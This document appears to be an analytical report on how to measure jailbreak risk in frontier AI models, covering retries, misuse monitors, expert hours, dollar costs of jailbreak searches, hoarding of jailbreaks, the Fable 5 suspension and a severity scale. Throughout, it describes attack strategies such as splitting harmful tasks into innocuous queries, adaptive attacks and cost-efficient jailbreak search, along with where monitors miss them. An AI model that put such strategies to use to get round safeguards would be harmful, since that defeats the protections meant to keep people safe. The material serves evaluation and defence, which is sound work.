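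Feng and colleagues used a hundred tries per request to predict the success rate after a thousand, with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on a single try but stronger after fifteen. Their figures count compliant answers, and the number of correct answers could grow more slowly.

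Independence can also fail when the developer suspends accounts. If an account is suspended after the tenth refusal, the eleventh try never happens, and a formula that assumes fifty tries would overstate the risk.

Steps in a project also tend to fail together, so multiplying their individual success rates underestimates an attacker's chance of completing the whole project. In Kothamasu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70% of the individual checks, and there were about four checks per task. If the checks were independent, it would have passed all of them on roughly 24% of tasks, but it did so on 48%. An early mistake can make the steps that depend on it fail too, which concentrates the failures in fewer tasks.

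Retries help an attacker complete a long project only if the attacker notices which steps have failed. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds 35% of the time. Retrying each failed step once raises the success rate to 99% per step and 90% for the project. An attacker who notices only half of the failures succeeds 57% of the time, and one who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one stays at 35%, however many more answers the model gives. A tester who allows retries should therefore say how the attacker checks the answers.

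### What the attacker has before detection

A developer who monitors a series of queries can stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, so a test should measure what the attacker has recovered by the time the developer steps in. Suppose a project needs ten answers, and each query carries an independent 10% risk that the developer blocks it and closes the account. The attacker gets all ten answers 35% of the time, and about six on average. Whether six answers are worth anything depends on the project, so a tester should grade the assembled result as it stands when the block occurs.

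*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) comes close to this by scoring when a monitor raises its first flag. It marks the point where an AI agent first commits to something harmful and the point where the agent carries out the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between these two points. For split tasks, this window was typically ten messages long.

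The researchers tested 17 monitor setups, limiting each to false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful split tasks from harmless ones, with an AUC (the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one) of 0.95. But all the monitors were poor at placing the first flag inside the window, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would overestimate how much they stop.

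A tester measuring recovered capability should count early flags separately from late ones, because only an early flag stops an attacker before the agent has finished the job. Pramod and colleagues give no credit for either. They exclude early flags because a monitor that interrupts before anything harmful has happened is a nuisance to honest users. The conversations in their study are also partly artificial, since a single model wrote both the agent's messages and the tool results.

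Brown and colleagues compared detection on single queries with detection across a user's history. A standard guard model could barely distinguish their decomposition queries from harmless ones (an AUC of 0.60), but did better on jailbreaks (0.71). Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. A larger model scored 0.71 on single decomposition queries and 0.86 when it could read a user's most suspicious past queries together.

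Even that monitor would be hard to use. In a test where one in ten of an attacker's queries was harmful, a setting that caught 90% of attackers also flagged so many other users that more than four fifths of those flagged were not attackers. All monitoring of this kind is also much less effective when the developer can't link an attacker's accounts. Brown and colleagues measured recovery and detection in separate experiments, so the 50.6% for GPT-5 is what an attacker recovers if nobody intervenes.

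Splitting also happens outside experiments. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign, breaking multi-stage intrusions into requests that looked plausible in isolation and keeping the context across sessions. Anthropic responded in part by identifying and banning the accounts, so linking queries to accounts can work against a sophisticated group. The bans don't show how much help the attackers had already received.

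Brown and colleagues also cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but never asked directly how to build a bomb. A search engine could probably have answered much of this. If so, the model gave him little uplift, even though its safeguards detected no warning in his questions.

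## Setting and pricing the attacker's effort

The estimate that decomposition recovered about 29% of what GPT-5 could have added is for an attacker who had a small free model as a helper and could make twelve calls per question. Every recovery figure depends on limits like these, and a developer who doesn't know them can't tell whether a curious student could carry out the attack or only a well-funded team could.

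Testers most often report effort as time, but a professional at breaking safeguards can do in an hour what takes a beginner many hours. Attackers can make up for some missing skill by paying for automated attempts, and a program that generates and scores attacks greatly reduces the manual work. Attackers also need accounts. Someone who triggers the filters thousands of times will have to keep opening new ones unless the developer rarely bans users.

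Invited testers may need fewer hours than an equally skilled outsider. A developer has no reason to ban people it has asked to attack its model, and the companies that searched Astra for jailbreaks could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. But testers stop when the test ends, while an attacker can go on for months.

### Recovery as a curve

A tester can report the recovered share at several levels of effort instead of one. The table gives invented results for two guarded models, again with a ceiling of 80 correct answers and a baseline of 30.

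| Expert time | Model A, correct answers | Model A, recovered share | Model B, correct answers | Model B, recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0% | 30 | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 65 | 70% | 30 | 0% |
| 1 hour | 70 | 80% | 32 | 4% |
| 7 hours | 72 | 84% | 65 | 70% |
| 40 hours | 74 | 88% | 72 | 84% |

After one hour, the attacker has recovered most of what model A could add and almost nothing from model B. The forty-hour results alone would not show this difference, because by then the two models look about equally well protected. The top rows matter to a developer worried about impulsive or unskilled attackers, and the last row matters to one worried about a patient group.

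The table keeps the baseline at 30 for simplicity, but forty hours with free tools would probably raise it, which would lower the shares in the last row.

A single attacker usually recovers little of the refused capability until a jailbreak works, and then a lot at once, so the curve of recovery against effort is close to a step. Averaging over many attackers would smooth the curve, but few testers have enough attackers to do this. A practical minimum is to report how long the search for a jailbreak took, who did it, and what share of the capability they recovered once they had one that worked.

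Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers the lowest end of the curve, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the success rate on chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of fifty would succeed would be 51% against Astra and 95% against Gemini. The real curves are probably flatter, since repeated tries on the same request are rarely independent.

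### Hours of expert work

The best-known measurements of attacker effort are in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

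The time also varies widely by subject and developer. In December 2025, Davies said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about thirty minutes and others about five hours. A single figure for a model, or for the industry, would therefore hide differences nearly as large as the 40-fold improvement.

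More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. In data from a public attack competition, scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the improvement mainly to companies' work on their safeguards, which would also explain why the improvement is so uneven.

According to the report, the universal jailbreaks that the institute found in every system extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards, which implies a recovered share close to 100%. However, the caption to the 40-fold comparison includes the caveat that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Strictly, seven hours is the time needed to obtain compliance, and the share recovered in that time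 is less certain.

One search per system is also a very small sample. If an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of searching, a single seven-hour search is compatible with a true average anywhere from about two hours to 280. Under the same assumption, search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 39 or more about 5% of the time. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the 40-fold difference, especially since the earlier system was broken by an attack that was already public. The later system was therefore probably much harder to jailbreak, but the 40-fold figure is too imprecise to use as a multiplier in a forecast.

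The attack time in hours has been reported for at least one 2026 model, GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final result. The six hours aren't comparable with the earlier series, because cybersecurity and biology have different safeguards.

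Other assessments of 2026 models are harder to place on a curve. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. Both statements come from the developers, and neither helps someone estimate an attacker's costs without the number of testers, the hours they spent and the share of capability they recovered.

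### Pricing a jailbreak in dollars

FAR.AI's comparison of four companies measures effort in money. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, someone could find the ingredients of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. The building blocks can be combined in more than 10^8 valid ways, of which the researchers drew 1,000 at random and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

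Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tested each combination on eight requests in each of five domains. If it succeeded on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tested it on another 24 there, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on all 72. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to clear FAR.AI's 75% bar in this last round in at least one domain.

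| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost of a random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the average cost by the number of jailbreaks gives a total search cost of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

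Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost an attacker to find one universal jailbreak in a chosen domain. This attacker works through the combinations one at a time, tries each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The survivors face a longer test of 103 attempts, which is enough to confirm with reasonable confidence that a jailbreak clears the 75% bar. The attacker stops at the first one that passes. The formula is

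expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

Suppose, for example, that an attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of candidates pass a first test of eight attempts. The longer test reuses those eight attempts and adds 95 more, so the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in fifty passes both tests, a success costs 50 × 17.5 × $0.05, or about $44, before the correction for redundancy.

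That correction reduces the credit for near-duplicates. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks in the pair, excluding any blocks that all the candidates have. Ten equally good jailbreaks with a pairwise overlap of 0.6 would count as only about 1.6 distinct ones. Dividing the actual count by the distinct count gives a redundancy of about 6.4, which would raise the $44 in the example to about $280.

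For Grok 4.5, this method gives $102 for chemistry, $136 for radiological and nuclear weapons, $164 for explosives and $206 for cybersecurity. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimates in the same four domains range from $307 to $581. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

### Why $58 and $206 describe the same model

The $58 average for Grok counts a success in any of the five domains, while the sequential estimates require a success in a particular domain. The sequential attacker also pays for a longer confirmation test, and the formula gives less weight to jailbreaks that barely meet the success threshold. The redundancy correction then raises the cost further.

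The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. Cybersecurity was Grok's cheapest domain by average cost, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the sequential estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains that were jailbroken, probably because many of the cybersecurity jailbreaks resembled each other or only just passed. Timm and colleagues are right that the order of the models doesn't depend on the measure, but someone deciding which of Grok's safeguards to repair first would get opposite answers from the two measures.

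Near-duplicates probably should not raise the estimate of this attacker's effort. If 63 of 1,000 combinations work and the attacker draws them at random, the first success comes after about sixteen draws on average, even if all 63 are versions of one idea. Correcting for near-duplicates makes more sense when measuring how exposed the model is, because the developer can stop all the working jailbreaks with one patch if they share an idea, but needs several patches if they use several independent ideas.

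The 103-attempt test may also overstate what a real attacker spends. Researchers need it to justify calling a jailbreak universal, but a person with ten questions can just check whether the jailbreak gets those ten answered. The quick first test affects the estimate even more, because an attacker who skipped it and ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay roughly five to eleven times as much, for example $719 instead of $102 for Grok on chemistry. The dollar amounts are therefore best used to compare models tested in the same way.

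These prices also leave out most of the human work. FAR.AI's figure is for an attacker who already has its software, and it excludes wages. A few hours of a skilled person's time would probably cost more than the model's answers, at $58 for a jailbreak.

The price also leaves out account bans, which matter most for the strongest models. Against Grok, a random search succeeds after about sixteen candidates, or a few hundred prompts at most before the final test. If only one candidate in 333 worked, the attacker would send about 2,700 dangerous prompts in the first round of tests alone. If the developer closed each account after fifty such prompts, the attacker would need more than fifty accounts. A test through an account that the developer leaves open can't measure how much bans add to the price.

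### What an expert adds

The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because there were only half as many expert-guided combinations as random ones. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert-guided ones on Grok 4.5, a twelvefold difference. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%, about a 26-fold difference.

The expert did this mainly by leaving out building blocks that rarely help and using the effective ones more often. These choices weren't tailored to any particular model or domain, so someone attacking only Gemini might do better still. Most of the jailbreaks found at random were universal in only one domain, while the expert's more often worked in three or more.

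Even so, the expert didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A low-effort random search can therefore show where a weak model is vulnerable, but it badly underestimates how vulnerable the model is to an experienced attacker. Whether the same holds for strong models is unknown, because there were no successes to compare.

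One red-teamer produced all 500 combinations. A different person might have had better or worse habits, so a tester who wants to measure the middle of an effort curve would need several people at each skill level.

### What finding nothing shows

When a search finds no successes, the rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut, gives an upper limit on the share of combinations that work. If that share is p, the chance of seeing no success in n random draws is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 0.3%.

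If 0.3% of 10^8 combinations worked, there would still be 300,000 working jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have none, but the random search can't distinguish between zero and several hundred thousand. The graders also missed some real successes, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

A random searcher's effort depends on the share of candidates in the pool that work, not on how many there are. At 0.3%, finding one takes about 333 candidates on average. The absolute number matters for someone who can search selectively, as the expert did on Grok and Gemini. The expert-guided search failed 500 times on each of the two strong models, which is some evidence that selective search doesn't work on them. By the same rule, probably fewer than about 0.6% of the combinations the expert would choose work.

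FAR.AI uses the limit of 333 candidates to estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200 on average. A lucky attacker could pay less. If the true average were $14,200, someone who spent a tenth of that would have almost a 10% chance of success.

The estimate is also the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. When nearly every candidate fails the first eight attempts, screening should make the search about thirteen times cheaper than running all 103 attempts on each. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who doesn't screen, the limit for one who does would be closer to $1,100. That is still more than Grok or Gemini cost, but it would be less than twice Gemini's $581 in cybersecurity instead of about 24 times. The number of jailbreaks found, 63 and 18 against none,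 is stronger evidence that the models differ.

GPT-5.5 shows that a failed random search can reveal little about what experts can find. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of June 29, 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. The AI Security Institute had earlier found one for cybersecurity in six hours. The two teams used different requests, and OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute's attack, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. But the difference in results is what one would expect if a person who studies how a model responds can find attacks that are missing or very rare in a fixed pool.

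The rule of three also works for hours, if testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate. If testers in a bounty program, in which a developer pays outsiders for jailbreaks, spend 3,000 hours without success, the average time to find one is above 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. This figure isn't directly comparable to the institute's six or seven hours, because the hours aren't interchangeable. Three hundred people who each spend ten hours may all try the same obvious ideas, without any of them getting as far as one specialist with two uninterrupted weeks.

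Anthropic put its first constitutional classifiers through thousands of hours of red-teaming. Davies's team, which worked with Anthropic on those classifiers, still found and reported a number of attacks. Many hours of failed attempts are good evidence that casual attackers will fail. For skilled attackers, the number of hours the best participants spent is more informative than the total.

### Attacks the search left out

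Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that FAR.AI's results shouldn't be taken as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair reason not to read much into the 249 jailbreaks found for Gemini in the two searches, since an attacker needs only one and FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. It is a weaker defense of the safeguards, because each of those jailbreaks worked on at least three quarters of the dangerous requests in some domain. Shah also noted that Google uses several layers of protection. FAR.AI attacked the model through Google's own service, so any layer that acts immediately had a chance to work, though later account checks may not have.

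A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which repeatedly change a prompt in response to the target model's behavior. This makes the strong models look more robust than they are. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. They excluded these attacks because searching separately for each model and request would have been too expensive across the whole test.

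*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) suggests that this exclusion matters. It tested both models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. The models resisted most attacks. Disguising the text in a fixed way almost never worked anymore, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks. FAR.AI therefore priced Fable 5 using methods that Anthropic has largely learned to stop, and gave no price for the methods that still work.

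Tests with small budgets can also appear to disagree. Two days before FAR.AI published its results, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had bypassed the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%. This is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal biology jailbreak, because FAR.AI looked for a single technique that works on 75% of requests, while one harmful answer is enough to show that a model isn't fully resistant. A person with five turns can also respond to what the model says, but FAR.AI's follow-up messages were fixed in advance.

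Such results would be easier to compare on an effort curve if each tester stated the number of turns, whether the attack could adapt, and what counted as success. The 88% would then fall near the low end of the effort scale, with success defined as obtaining some dangerous information. FAR.AI's result would fall at higher effort, with success defined as a reusable jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks that one person finds and many use

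The effort of finding a jailbreak is the right measure for the first attacker, but anyone who gets a copy needs only the effort of using it. If an expert spends seven hours on a search and shares the result with a hundred people before the developer fixes the problem, the search time averages about four minutes per person. The ten minutes that the AI Security Institute needed for the earlier of its two systems don't include the time spent discovering the weakness, because someone else had already found it.

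Old jailbreaks can keep working on new models. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past this model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are freely available, so an attacker could also remove its refusals without a jailbreak.

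Developers of well-defended closed models can patch a jailbreak once they know about it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they rebuilt the underlying ideas in new forms. A shared jailbreak may therefore stop working while slightly altered versions still work. To measure the effect of sharing, testers should report the cost of applying a known jailbreak separately from the cost of finding a new one, and record how long the developer takes to block both the original and simple variations of it.

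### Jailbreaks that attackers keep for later

Publicizing a jailbreak makes it more likely that the developer will fix it, and even private use can give it away. Attackers who understand this have a reason to wait for a more capable model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* expresses the choice in a simple model. Suppose a saved jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so that its chance of still working halves every h months. Suppose also that its value to the attacker rises by one unit each time the capability of AI models doubles, which takes τ months. Using it today is worth one unit. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

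value = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The expected value is highest when the attacker waits Δ = h / ln 2 − τ, or about 1.44h − τ. If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. With that figure, waiting helps only if the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is a little over four months and raises the expected value by 22%. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is thirteen months and almost doubles the expected value.

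The result depends on the attacker having only one chance to use the jailbreak. Attackers have less reason to wait if they can use it quietly now and still use it later, or if their project needs only what today's models can do. The assumption about value is a guess, as the essay acknowledges, because a stronger model might add little in one field and a great deal in another. The essay's model makes it plausible that some capable attackers are holding back, but it provides no evidence of how many.

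When people keep their best attacks secret, real misuse cases and public forums will underrepresent those attacks, and a bounty program will miss them if the finder expects to gain more by waiting than by claiming the reward. A red team that invents its own attacks is less affected because it doesn't depend on what others reveal, but it may be less skilled than the people keeping their attacks secret.

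Testers could measure the half-life, h, by keeping a private collection of working jailbreaks and rerunning it on each new release. If half of a large collection still worked after six months, h would be about six months for jailbreaks that nobody had used or reported. The results would also show how much of the effort spent on one model carries over to the next, since an attacker with a working jailbreak doesn't have to repeat the search.

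## Rating the severity of a jailbreak that has been found

When someone reports a working jailbreak, the developer has to judge how much dangerous ability it restores and how urgently to respond. The report may contain only a few example answers, far too few to calculate what share of the refused capability the jailbreak recovers. In June 2026, one such report led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for nearly three weeks.

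### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Researchers at Amazon, which The Stack describes as a major partner and supplier of computing power to Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

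On June 12, the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government's reasons are poorly documented. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported on June 17 that the letter was still unreleased and that people were speculating about a jailbreak. The Stack relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's findings had alarmed the Commerce Department. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the jailbreak looking minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the day the order arrived, says that the letter cited national security without specifics and that officials had given the company only verbal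 evidence.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their negotiations had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the added limits as a response to the government's concerns.

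Anthropic's description of the jailbreak became more detailed. On June 12, it said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. Only the June 30 account mentions the exploit code.

### What weaker models could reproduce

Anthropic's main evidence that the jailbreak was minor is a set of retests. It reports that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also reports that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If the retests were fair, the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new.

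Anthropic's retests are weaker evidence about the technique than about the answers it produced. Suppose some software has twelve easy flaws and eight hard ones, and weaker models can find only the easy ones. If Amazon's researchers had tried the jailbreak on a part of the code with only the easy flaws, Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 would both have found all twelve, and the gain would have looked like zero. On the full code, the jailbroken Fable 5 might have found between twelve and twenty. Anthropic could measure the gain by using Mythos 5 as the ceiling and the weaker models as the baseline, on flaws hard enough that their results differ. It states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the retests it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in the report.

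Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on the technique. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. So for the flaws in Amazon's report, the fix may have changed which model answers more than it changed what the attacker learns.

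### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests within the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, without unblocking the behavior that the safeguards are mainly meant to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because what an attacker can do with them is limited. As of June 30, it considered every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 to be minor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's search also found no universal jailbreak for the model in July.

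The exploit code in Amazon's report is hard to place in this scheme. A more detailed list that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return rates finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models can also find it and high-risk if they can't. It rates exploit development as high-risk regardless of what other models can do. If the code counts as exploit development, Amazon's technique unblocked something that Fable 5 was meant to refuse, even though Haiku 4.5 could do it too. But the code may have been too simple to count, since code that demonstrates a flaw is often far from a usable attack.

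These grades also mostly measure how broadly a jailbreak works. A universal jailbreak would get the highest grade even if the model were no better than free tools and so gave attackers nothing new.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a scale that scores what the attacker gains separately from how widely the technique works. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among those partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

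| Axis | What the scorer judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
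| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore be very useful to an expert hacker but require expert prompting. Bad output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise if only an expert can tell which answers work.

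The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that works on every request at the first try could score high on the other three axes even if it gave attackers only information they could already look up. Amazon's finding would also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's retests are right and cover everything the technique could do.

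Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum. Reviewers can raise it but not lower it. They might raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another. This rule makes it harder for a developer to understate the severity of a jailbreak in its own product once it has set the scores. The developer still uses judgment in setting them, above all in deciding whether the capability gain is zero or small.

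Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes ties with one that scores 1 on all four. The first gives expert-level help with one task to the few people who can get the technique and make it work, while the second gives slight help with a few tasks. Whether they are equally serious depends on the task and on who has the technique, which is presumably why reviewers may raise the level.

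Another scale, from the bug-bounty company 0DIN, scores jailbreak techniques from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. That makes sense for ranking techniques by how much repair work they call for. But the scale has no axis for capability gain, so a technique can score high even if its outputs tell the attacker nothing new.

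### How the same answer gets a different level

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can. The gain is large, so the jailbreak gets a high rating. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, it adds nothing to what the attacker could already do, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

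The example involves finding a flaw, but other kinds of help may stay valuable longer. Attackers can build exploits from public vulnerability reports and patches, which is why Fable 5's safeguards block automatic exploit writing. Once a flaw is public, help with finding it is of little use, but help with exploiting it could be very valuable until people install the patch. A scorer therefore needs to rate the specific task the jailbreak unblocks and date the rating. The rating could also rise later, because a secret jailbreak gains points for discoverability if it leaks.

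For Log4Shell, a rating of zero today seems right because defenders have caught up too. They know about the flaw, can scan for it and have had years to patch it. A Frontier Model Forum report on cyber risk similarly notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. When the baseline rises because rival AI models have improved, the capability gain also falls to zero, but attackers have become more dangerous and defenders may not have caught up.

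Repeating this over several releases can hide a large change. In the invented example below, each new closed model, when jailbroken, can do eight more out of a hundred dangerous tasks than already widely available tools can. By the time the next model comes out, widely available tools can do those eight tasks too.

| Release | Tasks possible with existing tools | Tasks possible with the jailbroken model | Gain over current tools | Gain over the tools at first release |
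|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 38 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 38 | 46 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 46 | 54 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 54 | 62 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 62 | 70 | 8 | 40 |

If a gain of eight tasks counts as low, each of the five jailbreaks gets a low score for capability gain, even though together they take attackers from 30 tasks to 70. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this kind of gradual escalation "risk creep". A fixed baseline would reveal it, but the report warns that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline would also still count Log4Shell as a major discovery. The forum does not settle which baseline to use.

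The two baselines suit different decisions. Withdrawing the fifth model would take only eight tasks away from attackers, so the current baseline is right for deciding what to do about that model. That baseline can't show whether the industry is releasing too much, because each developer can cite the others' models to justify releasing its own. Scorers could report both gains, as in the last two columns.

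Raters also need a rule for which tools count as the baseline. Anthropic's retests included its own older models and GPT-5.5, which their developers could restrict or withdraw. Downloadable models are a firmer baseline because nobody can recall the copies people already have. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that, in tests by the data company Scale, the leading downloadable model broke the rules on 44% of 1,849 misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%. These figures count any answer that complied with the request, whether or not it was useful.

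When the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company could count the other jailbroken models as existing tools and rate the gain from its own model as zero. Nobody would then have a serious finding to fix. The baseline should therefore leave out help that attackers can get only by using the same jailbreak on other companies' models.

### Bypasses that reveal nothing new

Anthropic holds that a jailbreak matters to the extent that it takes attackers beyond existing tools. It argued in June that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If every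 model has a bypass, evaluators learn little about how a particular model compares with the rest by finding one.

Overblocking also harms defenders, who use AI to find vulnerabilities so that they can fix them. Anthropic notes that the US government has long considered responsible disclosure of newly found flaws to be in the national interest in most cases. A rule that treated all help with finding vulnerabilities as dangerous would take a useful tool from defenders, while attackers could still get the same help from other models.

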